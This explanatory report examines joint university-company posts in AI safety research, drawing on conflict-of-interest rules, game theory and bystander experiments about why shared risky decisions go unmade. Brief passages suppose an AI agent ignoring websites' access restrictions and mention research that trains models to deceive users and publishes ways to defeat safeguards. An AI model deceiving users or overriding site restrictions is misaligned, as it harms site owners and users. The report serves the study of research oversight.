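# Joint university and company posts in AI safety research: who answers for risky decisions

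## Joint posts between universities and AI companies, and the two problems they raise

In a joint post, or dual affiliation, a researcher works for a university and a company at the same time. Such posts spread through artificial intelligence in the second half of the 2010s, largely because companies have computing power and data that few universities can match. They raise two problems in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it. Researchers often test the products of the companies that pay them, and some of their experiments could hurt people who have no involvement in the project.

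Joint posts raise two problems that are often discussed as one. Money may bias a researcher's judgement, and the university and the company may each leave a decision to the other, so that neither makes it.

Universities define a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, usually money, will influence a professional judgement. A professor who owns shares in a company therefore has a conflict even if the shares never influence their work. The conflict is institutional when the university itself gains from a study's result through equity, gifts or patents. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work competes with the hours and duties that a researcher owes their main employer.

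### Forms of split affiliation

A professor with a part-time joint appointment has two employers and two contracts. Helen Wright, in the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025), distinguishes this arrangement from consulting by the time involved, since the professor splits the week 50/50 or 80/20, whereas consulting traditionally takes one day. Each employer normally pays for its own share. The *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) from the University Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), a membership body for universities and companies, is a template for settling who owns the work. In it, the university gives up any claim to what the professor makes for the company, the company gives up any claim to what the professor makes for the university, and both acknowledge that the work for one is independent of the work for the other.

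That division is easy to apply to a professor who writes product code on Mondays and teaches on Tuesdays, but much harder to apply when a PhD student at the university probes the company's model, on the company's machines, under a supervisor who works for both. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Morrisett, Patel and colleagues, 2019) reports other solutions. Some companies automatically get a free licence to whatever their part-time professor produces at the university, and some professors keep everything in the public domain.

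Whether the company can forbid publication depends on the contract. UIDP (2020) lists eighteen points that a joint-employment agreement should settle, including the ability to publish, data rights, conflicts of interest, the position of students, travel and freedom-of-information requests. The list has no item on who approves a risky experiment. The drafters apparently did not consider this question, but its omission from a list of employment terms is weak evidence, since a university may deal with dangerous experiments elsewhere.

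A researcher on a leave of absence keeps the university post but works for the company, which normally pays the salary and owns the results. The University of Washington's computer science school lets professors extend this leave into something close to a permanent joint post. According to UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), the ordinary leave policy covers the first two years. After that, a professor can take leave for up to a third of the time with no end date, or for up to half the time for four years. A professor who wants to stay on half-time leave beyond those four years must resign half of the university post, and can then hold both jobs indefinitely. The university claims patent rights only to inventions within the scope of the university job, according to UW CoMotion's *Aligning your UW role with your startup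 founder role*.

A researcher on full leave is a company employee for publication purposes. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The former employee thought the prospect of review also influenced which projects people took on. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Brad Carson, who chairs a political action committee backed by Anthropic, said he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers had barred publication. He declined to name the firms. One account is anonymous and the other is second-hand, so they establish that companies use their power over publication but not how often they use it.

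A professor who consults for a company remains a full university employee and receives a separate fee from the company. Under the University of Washington's *UW Outside Professional Work Policy* (2019), consultants may not sign away intellectual property in which the university may have an interest, and any confidentiality clause must fit university policy. The intellectual property rule addresses a practical problem, as UW CoMotion warns that the ownership language in most consulting contracts is broad enough to cover university work by accident. On paper, the company can therefore keep its own secrets but cannot suppress the professor's university research.

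Academics who sit on a company's board or advisory panel mostly advise and vote, so the question of who owns research results seldom comes up. The company pays any fee, and confidentiality limits what members can tell the public. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, is a prominent example in AI safety.

In a company-funded university lab, the university employs the staff and usually owns the results, though a sponsor can pay for better terms. The University of Washington, for example, may accept an up-front fee in exchange for licence terms agreed before the research begins. If the sponsor has a right to delay or stop a paper, it will be in the same agreement. Company gifts also tend to accompany joint posts. In 2014 DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, recruited seven Oxford academics, three of whom remained professors there. Google gave their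 departments a "significant seven-figure sum", as Matthews (2018) reported in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*. Such a gift gives the university its own reason to keep the company happy.

### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

Facebook promoted the part-time post as "dual affiliation". By 2018 it had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on these terms, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was also a professor at New York University and spent 80% of his time at the company. In 2018 Facebook extended the programme to the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. LeCun defended it in an interview that GeekWire reported, saying that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP". Facebook also gave the universities millions so that professors could spend less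 time raising money.

In a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", Ben Recht of Berkeley, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation. Morrisett and colleagues, who spent the following months interviewing senior academics, company staff and officials, heard accounts consistent with the claim about students. Some students who did not work on company problems complained quietly that they could not get time with their advisers, and others may have picked company problems to get that time. The interviewers also worried about professors who judge academic work from a competing company, and about audiences who cannot tell whether a speaker represents the company or offers an independent view. They acknowledged that they had only conversations to go on and had not measured any of these effects.

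Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook's lab earlier in 2018, defended the arrangement to Axios. He felt no guilt, having paid his "dues to academia", and still advised Berkeley students while spending most of the week at Facebook. He said researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company. If that was true across the lab, it removes much of the worry about censorship, but it doesn't help a student whose adviser is elsewhere four days in five. This was also only one senior recruit's account of one company. When Matthews asked DeepMind whether its joint appointees faced limits on what they could publish, its spokeswoman did not answer.

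Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed splitting the week 50-50 instead of 80-20 as a compromise. Students would see more of their advisers, but the financial incentive to join a company would hardly change. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that tech companies paid the most sought-after researchers three to five times what a university could. At those rates, half a company salary is still more than a full academic one. The critics whom Axios interviewed preferred company money without company employment, in the form of endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. That would solve the problem of absent advisers but leave the university dependent on the sponsor.

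Almost all of this concerned time and loyalty, but Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, had a different objection. He told Matthews that the society allowed no joint appointments because it wanted to define its own rules and had its own ethics councils to decide its direction. He was concerned about whose committee would rule on a study if a researcher answered to two. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also Uber's chief scientist, faced the same question from within a joint post. A few months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Matthews asked him what he would do if the company rushed out a product before it was safe. Ghahramani said he would speak out, as a whistleblower should. Speaking out is a real check on the company, but it doesn't give the professor the power to stop the launch.

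### What has become of the model

LeCun has left Meta, formerly Facebook. Smith (2025) reported the planned departure in *Fortune*, a month after Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. He still holds both company and university posts. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yann LeCun*, he is now executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, and remains a professor at NYU.

Part-time company posts have become ordinary elsewhere. In January 2024, 19 of the 75 tenure-track professors at the University of Washington's computer science school held one, with companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the school, told UIDP that it had had "no significant problems" and that it gives students an additional faculty adviser if they work with such professors on company projects. Lazowska champions the scheme and was quoted in a newsletter for its supporters,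 but the extra adviser does directly address the complaint about students. Conflict of commitment came up at Washington more often than ownership did. In *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships*, Hall, Jain and Sarkar (2025) count dual appointments among the proven ways to bring universities and companies together and write that many universities now offer them.

The objection has lasted as well. In a June 2026 address on rebuilding ties with industry, Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, held up Washington's half-time posts as an example. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in almost the same words as the 2018 objection. "Academics should not have two masters," he wrote in *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (Fortnow, 2026), though he granted that both sides had reasons to want the arrangement.

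Many of the prominent academics who joined AI companies in 2026 are on leave from their universities. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on leave from the University of Toronto, announced his move to OpenAI's safety division in July, minutes after winning the top prize in mathematics. Tiku found the same arrangement among economists who study the effects of AI: Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic, Alexander Imas at Google, and Aaron Chatterji, on leave from Duke, as OpenAI's chief economist. By contrast, Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, has vowed never to work for a Big Tech company.

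### Risky decisions in AI safety research

A risky research decision is a choice to run, continue, publish or release research that could harm people outside the project. Safety researchers face several kinds of these decisions.

- Building a model with a dangerous trait in order to study it. A team might train a model to deceive its users, then check whether standard tests catch the deception. The model, or the recipe for it, could leak.
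- Testing agents on live systems. An agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as filling in forms or running code. Real websites make for a more realistic test than a simulation, and the people who run those websites bear the cost of a mistake.
- Experimenting on unwitting people, for instance to measure how well a chatbot persuades someone who takes it for a human. The best-known precedent in the technology industry is the study in which Facebook and Cornell researchers manipulated the moods of more than 600,000 users without asking them.
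- Publishing attack methods. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards helps the company to repair them, and helps anyone else who reads it first.
- Releasing weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. Once strangers have copied the file, nobody can recall it.

Universities already have one body that can stop a study, the ethics board, which must approve research on human subjects. In the United States, it is called an institutional review board (IRB). Of the choices above, only the experiment on unwitting people clearly falls within its remit.

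### Biased judgement and the missing decision owner

Suppose a professor spends half the week at a company and tests whether the company's model will help a user write malicious software. Of a thousand answers, forty are borderline. The professor alone decides how to score these, counts them all as harmless, and publishes a paper reporting no harmful answers. It is clear who made the decision, and the worry is that the company's salary influenced it.

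Suppose another professor, who also splits the week between a university and a company, wants to run an AI agent on public websites to test whether it respects their access restrictions. A university student writes the code and the company supplies the model. The university's ethics board replies that the study has no human subjects. The company's reviewers look for trade secrets, find none, and assume the university has dealt with everything else. The professor treats the lack of objections as permission and releases the agent. Nobody has decided whether the experiment was safe enough to run, even though nobody has bent their judgement to please whoever pays them. The decision had no owner, meaning no person or body with the duty to make it, the power to say no, and the blame if it went wrong.

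The usual remedy for bias is disclosure, perhaps with an independent check. This might work in the malware study, because a reader who knows about the salary can ask to see the forty answers, and a second scorer with no tie to the company can mark them again. In the website study, disclosing every payment would still leave no one responsible for approving the test. The remedy there is to name someone who must approve or refuse the test before it starts. That would do little for the malware study, where the professor already had that duty and power and may have used them badly.

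Fixing one problem can cause the other. Universities often ask a person with a conflict of interest to step aside. If that person is the only one on campus who understands the model, and the university appoints no replacement, the decision goes from having a possibly biased owner to having none. A university might also name an owner with no company ties and still get a biased judgement, because that person may hope to work at the company, and disclosure forms don't cover jobs people only hope to get. Casper told Tiku that most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic.

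## Why a shared decision can go unmade: theory and laboratory experiments

If the agent in the website study damaged a site it visited, the site's owner could blame the student who wrote the code, the professor who released the agent, the company that supplied the model, or the university, whose ethics board turned the study away without looking at its risks. Each of them contributed something and can name someone who contributed more. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

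### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government policy, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Two usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask of each person whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) returns to the problem in the context of complex organisations.

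Blaming the person at the top is even less useful for a joint post, because the university's president and the company's chief executive have no common superior who could answer for both. Thompson's own test works better. The professor in the website study meets it, because the professor released the agent, could have found out that nobody had assessed the risk, and acted under no compulsion. The company's reviewers are harder to judge, since they may not have known that anyone expected them to look for more than trade secrets.

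The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations covered by the phrase "many hands". In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome, while in fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of it. The website study looks fragmented, since the student answers for any error in the code and the professor answers for the release. This division only settles who is to blame after the damage is done, and the professor still doesn't know whose permission to get beforehand.

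In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three further barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restated all four for machine learning. Under the three she added, developers can present bugs as unavoidable and deny responsibility for the harm the bugs cause, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies can own software without accepting liability for what it does. All three excuses would be available after the website study. The student could call the damage a glitch of the kind every model produces, the professor could say that the agent chose to ignore the restriction, and the company could point to terms of use that disclaim the loss.

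People who expect to escape blame have less reason to check for danger. How much less depends on how burdensome checking is and what they expect others to do, and we can work this out with a simple game.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) in which any one member of a group can secure a benefit for everybody by making a sacrifice, but each would rather someone else made it. Diekmann connected the game with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to feel less responsible, or do less, when others could also act.

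Suppose each of N parties could review a risky project. A review costs the reviewer c, and one review is enough. If nobody reviews the project, every party loses b, which is larger than c. The parties choose at the same time, without consulting each other.

A party on its own will pay c for a review to avoid losing b. With two or more parties, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, because a party that expects someone else to review can save its money. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. This game has exactly one equilibrium in which all parties use the same strategy, and in it each declines to review with some probability q.

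A party will leave its choice to chance only if reviewing and abstaining cost it the same on average. Reviewing costs c for certain. Abstaining costs b, but only if all the other N − 1 parties abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Therefore:

c = b × q^(N−1), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that all N parties abstain and nobody reviews is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives this probability for c/b = 0.2, where a review costs a fifth of the possible loss.

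| Parties | Chance that each abstains | Chance that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding parties adds potential reviewers, but each becomes so much less willing to review that the group as a whole does worse. *Let George Do It*, a later account of the game, draws the same conclusion for groups of any size.

With two parties, both review 64% of the time and neither does 4% of the time, so wasted effort is far more common than a missed review. A 4% failure rate might be tolerable where mistakes do little harm, but the rate climbs quickly as reviews cost more relative to the possible loss. If a review costs half the possible loss, both parties abstain a quarter of the time. Sharing a decision can itself raise this ratio of cost to loss (c/b). If two institutions expect to split the blame, each stands to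 lose half as much, which raises c/b from 0.2 to 0.4 and the failure rate from 4% to 16%.

The loss b also includes only what the party itself would suffer. If a dangerous model leaks and the harm falls on strangers, b may be smaller than c, so even a sole reviewer would skip the review. The owner of a decision therefore needs to take the blame if it goes wrong, as well as have the duty and power to make it.

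The game also has equilibria in which one particular party always reviews and the others never do, so no review is missed or duplicated. But the parties have to know which of them is the reviewer, and they can settle this by naming the reviewer in a contract.

In laboratory experiments, the theory predicts individuals' choices better than group outcomes. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of various sizes. As the theory predicts, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, the reverse of the prediction. The lower rows of the table are therefore poor forecasts for large groups, though joint posts seldom involve more than two or three institutions.

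### Compulsory review and redundant safeguards

Adding a second reviewer clearly helps if both institutions must review the project whatever the other does. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of dangerous problems and their mistakes are independent. Both miss a problem 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. But if the second institution's review is optional, the first still has a reason to put less effort into its own.

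Two optional reviews can catch more or fewer problems than one compulsory review, depending on how often each party reviews. Suppose each party catches 80% of problems when it reviews. A sole compulsory reviewer then catches 80%. Two optional reviewers together catch 87% if each reviews 80% of the time, but 73% if each reviews 60% of the time. The break-even point is a review rate of about 69%. An optional second reviewer therefore does harm when the parties are reluctant enough to review. A compulsory second reviewer helps as long as the reviewers are independent and keep up their effort.

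The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that organisations meet those conditions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. An extra guard may be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may slacken when they know that others are on duty. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

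All of these effects could occur when a university and a company review the same research. If both rely on the company's own test results, they will tend to miss the same problems. In the worst case, two reviewers who each catch 80% of problems will catch only the same 80% together. If their errors are independent but each relaxes because the other is there, and so catches only 55%, together they will catch just under 80%, about as many as one careful reviewer would catch alone. A professor who knows that two committees will look at a proposal may also send them a bolder one.

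### One researcher with two employers

A professor in a joint post has two principals, the economists' term for those who give someone else work to do. The university rewards papers and well-taught students, and the company rewards results it can use. If neither rewards time spent working out how an experiment might hurt outsiders, the professor has a reason to spend that time on something else, even without wanting to please either employer.

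Either employer could oversee the safety of the work, but it would carry the whole burden and share the benefit with the other, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. The professor may also be the only person who knows what both employers have looked at, and could easily come to believe, and tell each employer, that the other has dealt with the risks.

When the employers disagree, the result depends on whether one refusal is enough to stop a project. Suppose each employer would wrongly approve one dangerous project in ten, and their errors are independent. Then 19% of dangerous projects go ahead if the professor needs only one approval, and 1% if the professor needs both. But if each employer also wrongly refuses one safe project in ten, requiring both approvals stops 19% of safe projects. A professor who can choose which employer to ask in effect needs only one approval, even if there is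 no written rule to that effect.

### Bystanders

The best-known experiments on shared responsibility were prompted by a 1964 *New York Times* report that at least 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and none had phoned the police. The experiments have held up better than the report, which later researchers questioned. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, it is unclear whether any neighbours heard Genovese's cries and failed to alert the authorities.

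Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 New York University students to discuss personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

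Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the man's voice cut out, about two minutes in. This fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Every student who thought they were alone eventually went for help, but more than a third of those who believed four others were listening never did. The samples were small, with 13 students in each of these two conditions.

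The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended, and had never decided against it. The website study went wrong in much the same way.

Each listener in a group was less likely to act, but a group has more people who might. Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one person helps, applied to the rates at the end of the seizure, gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five, so by then the victim's chances were about the same in all three cases. But help was slower to come from the groups of five. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having gone for help, while nobody in those groups had gone. Delay would matter to a committee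 if the experiment it was reviewing started while members were still wondering whether to object, though a minute would hardly matter to a committee that meets once a month.

Later studies mostly found the same reluctance. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others had a modest effect, lowering helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other.

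In one experiment, the bystander effect almost disappeared when the situation was more dangerous. Peter Fischer and three co-authors had participants witness a man becoming violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reported that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of people went to help if they were alone and only 6% if someone else was with them. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. The composition of the group also matters, since Mark Levine and Simon Crowther found that women were more willing to step in among other women and less willing among men. The number of bystanders alone can't easily explain that difference.

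*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders each. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%. The study counted calming gestures as well as physical intervention, and it did not measure how the same people would have acted alone. The result is compatible with the laboratory finding, since each person can be more hesitant in a crowd even though a larger crowd is more likely to produce a helper.

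The danger in an AI experiment is often a matter of opinion until something goes wrong, whereas anyone can see that a street fight needs stopping. Fischer's low-danger condition, in which the aggressor was a skinny man, is therefore probably the better comparison. However, the people around a joint post usually know one another, which should make them readier to speak up.

### Shifting blame and hiding in a group

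Employers can hand a decision to someone else, which nobody in a bystander experiment can do. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested what they gain by doing so. They put students at Zurich's universities into groups of four with 20 points to divide. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. The dictator could also pass the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two remaining players could then give up 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

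Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictators lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The dictators seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% did when it was not. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split themselves. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first half to 66% in the second, while the punishers continued to spare the dictators who delegated.

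Blame shifted only partly. Dictators who let a die decide, and got the unfair split, still lost 2.98 points. The option to delegate hardly changed how the money was divided. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if the dictator could delegate, compared with 38% if the dictator could not.

The second player in this game knew that the decision was theirs and could not refuse it or pass it on. In the website study, nobody told the university that the decision had been left to it. Bartling and Fischbacher's results explain why an institution might want to leave an awkward decision to its partner, but they don't show what happens when the partner doesn't notice that it has been left the decision.

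Some people in a group do harm because they expect that somebody else will do it anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, €10 each to let a healthy mouse die. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have died without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards. Of those who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where eight mice died if any member took the money. In these groups 58.6% of people took it, including at least one in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

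Much of that last result follows from arithmetic. If eight people each have a 54% chance of refusing the money, as they did when alone, the chance that all eight refuse is below 1%. Nearly every group would therefore have lost its mice even if its members had behaved no worse than they did alone. The effect on behaviour is the rise of about 13 percentage points, which was strongest among people who thought their own refusal would probably make no difference. Roughly 18% of those who were certain it would make no difference still refused.

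Falk and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight. When the same groups played again, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people who decided alone hardly changed. In a version where group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, about 95% of those who knew the donation was already lost took the money.

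This is the one-approval rule with payment added, since a single yes was enough to do the harm. Adding people to such a group makes the harm more likely even if each person is as scrupulous as before, and the experiments suggest that people become somewhat less scrupulous. A researcher who expects another laboratory to run the dangerous experiment anyway is in the same position as a participant who expects the mice to die regardless.

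### Students and institutions

The people in these experiments were mostly students, acting for themselves, with minutes to decide and a few euros or francs at stake. A university and a company have weeks to decide, and they can talk to each other, which the students on the intercom could not do and the volunteer's dilemma rules out by assumption. Their lawyers can also name a reviewer in the contract, which settles in advance who must act. The 4% in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often two institutions overlook a risky study. Records of real projects and interviews with AI developers are better evidence on that.

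However, lawyers don't always help. Part of their job is to limit their client's liability, so an institution may be more deliberate and practised at shifting blame than a student would be. In both experiments with repeated rounds, people became more inclined to delegate or to take the money as they gained experience. Confidentiality can also stop each institution from seeing how the other is responding, as the intercom did in the experiment, if the company won't show the university what its reviewers examined and the university keeps its committee's discussions private.

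An institution also acts through its staff. A compliance officer who takes on an extra review gives up evenings to do it, while most of the loss from a missed danger falls on the employer or on strangers. For the officer, c is large and b is small, even if the university as a whole would willingly pay for the review. A contract that gives the duty to "the university" can therefore leave the same gap between the ethics board, the research office and the head of department, unless it names which of them must decide.

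## What publication records show about joint posts, company money and hidden ties

Scientific papers list their authors' employers and often name their funders, so researchers can count how often universities and companies work together and compare what they publish. These counts are mainly useful for studying biased judgement. A paper may mention an ethics board's approval, but it rarely names anyone who weighed the danger to outsiders, so publication records can't show whether the university or the company took charge of a project's risks.

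### How common joint posts are

Few scientists publish under both a university's name and a company's. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2021) examined the affiliations in 22 million articles. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), they found that fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company, whatever their discipline. This figure is rough because more than a fifth of the affiliations were of unknown type.

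Bosten and Kleinberg wanted to know how common conflicts of interest are in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Their definition is close to the one universities use, but it also covers any loyalty or emotion that tends to make a person's judgement less reliable. They argue that, by this definition, every academic with a company affiliation has a conflict.

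Researchers downloaded the field's main archive of papers, kept 58,687 from 2000 to 2024, and sorted the authors' affiliations using lists of company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH". At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

This count is broader than the definition behind it. It includes papers written entirely by company staff, though these made up less than 3% of the total. Another quarter of the papers had both company staff and outside co-authors. The figures don't distinguish a professor employed by Google from one who once wrote a paper with a Google engineer, so they measure contact between universities and companies but give little information about joint posts.

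Even contact between universities and companies is hard to count consistently. Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 36% of the archive's 2022 papers, but *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 13.3%. It also reports a share of 44% in its own random sample of 100 papers from one of the field's largest conferences that year. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found both a university and a company on 1,919 of 20,549 papers, or 9%, at two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. The teams searched different venues and probably differed in which organisations they counted as companies. They agree that collaboration grew quickly from about 2018, although Yamauchi and Katsurai found that it fell somewhat in 2022 and 2023.

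### The same researcher at the university and at the company

To study joint posts, Daniel Yue, then at Harvard Business School, searched a large publication database for authors at leading AI conferences who had listed a university and a company on the same paper. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965. Most were senior, and half had published their first paper by 2002. Most listed both affiliations in only one year, which looks more like a sabbatical or a short appointment than the long-running half-time posts at the University of Washington.

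Yue then collected everything these researchers published in the years when they had both affiliations. That gave 77,847 records, each pairing one paper with one researcher. A paper by two of the researchers appears twice, so the number of distinct papers is closer to 62,000. On 56% of the records, no author listed a company. The researchers apparently left out their company post when they published with their university team. Readers of those papers can't tell from the author list that an author also worked for a company that year.

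Yue studied whether company involvement makes research more influential. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. But companies hire people whose work already attracts attention, so this gap could exist even if the companies contributed nothing. Yue therefore compared each researcher's company papers with the same person's university papers from the same year.

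In 2018, Joelle Pineau divided her time between McGill University and Facebook. She published a paper with company colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. She also published papers with university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice, a smart wheelchair and the ethics of dialogue systems. Because she worked on both groups of papers at the same stage of her career, a difference in her talent or reputation can't explain a difference in their citations.

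To make this comparison across the whole sample, Yue gave each paper a company share between 0 and 1. If a paper has four authors, of whom one works only for a company, one splits their affiliation equally and two work only for universities, its company share is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. Yue then estimated an equation of this form:

citations = β × company share + researcher-and-year effect + university effect + team characteristics

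The researcher-and-year effect controls for anything about that person in that year, such as fame or a popular specialty. The team characteristics include the number of co-authors and how much they had published. β is the remaining difference in citations between a paper with only company affiliations and an otherwise similar paper with only university ones.

Yue's estimates of that difference, adjusted for how heavily each field cites, range from 12% to 44% in the company papers' favour. The estimates vary because a few papers have enormous numbers of citations, and each method handles them differently. Taking logarithms, which shrinks the influence of those papers, gives about 12%, a simple average gives 27%, and a model designed for counts gives 44%. Company papers were also about 64% more likely to be among the top 1% most cited. The citation results cover only papers published before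 2018, years before ChatGPT, because Yue waited five years for citations to accumulate. They come from a working draft of October 2023 that no later version appears to have replaced.

Papers with company involvement were also 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science. They were 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry, drops of 53% and 74% from low starting levels. Yue interprets this as a shift towards the companies' commercial interests, since the firms in the sample mostly sold software, telecommunications and chips.

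This result could appear even if joint posts took no one away from medicine. A researcher who does all their medical work at the university and all their language work at the company would produce the same pattern without publishing any fewer medical papers. Finding out whether joint posts take researchers away from medicine would require comparing their total output before and after they joined the company. The categories are also coarse. A paper on whether a model deceives its users and a paper on how to target advertisements could both count as computer science, so the study can't show whether joint posts move people towards or away from safety.

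Citations are a limited measure of safety. They show how much attention a paper received, and a flawed safety test can attract plenty. They also miss whatever a company withholds. Yue thought companies were unlikely to inflate their citation averages by suppressing weak papers, because they would more probably suppress papers that threatened their business, whatever the scientific quality. This is a reasonable defence of the citation estimate, but it also means a company could withhold every embarrassing safety result and barely change the average for the papers it does publish.

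Yue also spoke to AI researchers about how people with two affiliations divide their work. They said these colleagues are careful about which projects they do for which employer, because they worry about corporate interference in their university work. This protects academic freedom, but it also lets a researcher decide which employer's reviewers will see a risky project.

### Company money

A university laboratory can depend on a company even if none of its staff work for that company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) was an early attempt to measure this dependence, using the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish whether 149 of the professors had received grants or awards from large technology companies, and 77 had. That is 52% of the 149, but 29% of all 267.

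The choice of denominator matters even more for the 49 professors who had written about the ethics of AI. Nineteen had received company money directly, which is 58% of the 33 whose funding was known, or 39% of the whole group. Abdalla and Abdalla then added internships, consulting, past jobs and any company funding during the professors' own training, which raised the total to 32 of the 33 with enough information to judge. But an internship from fifteen years ago is a much weaker reason for doubt than a current grant, and the remaining 16 professors might have had fewer ties. The four universities are also among the partners companies seek most. The data end in April 2020 and are best read as an early sign that company money was common at the top of the field.

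*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) examined the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Between 2018 and 2022 they funded about 10%, while governments and charities funded 51%. The study counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, so some of the money came from firms smaller than Big Tech.

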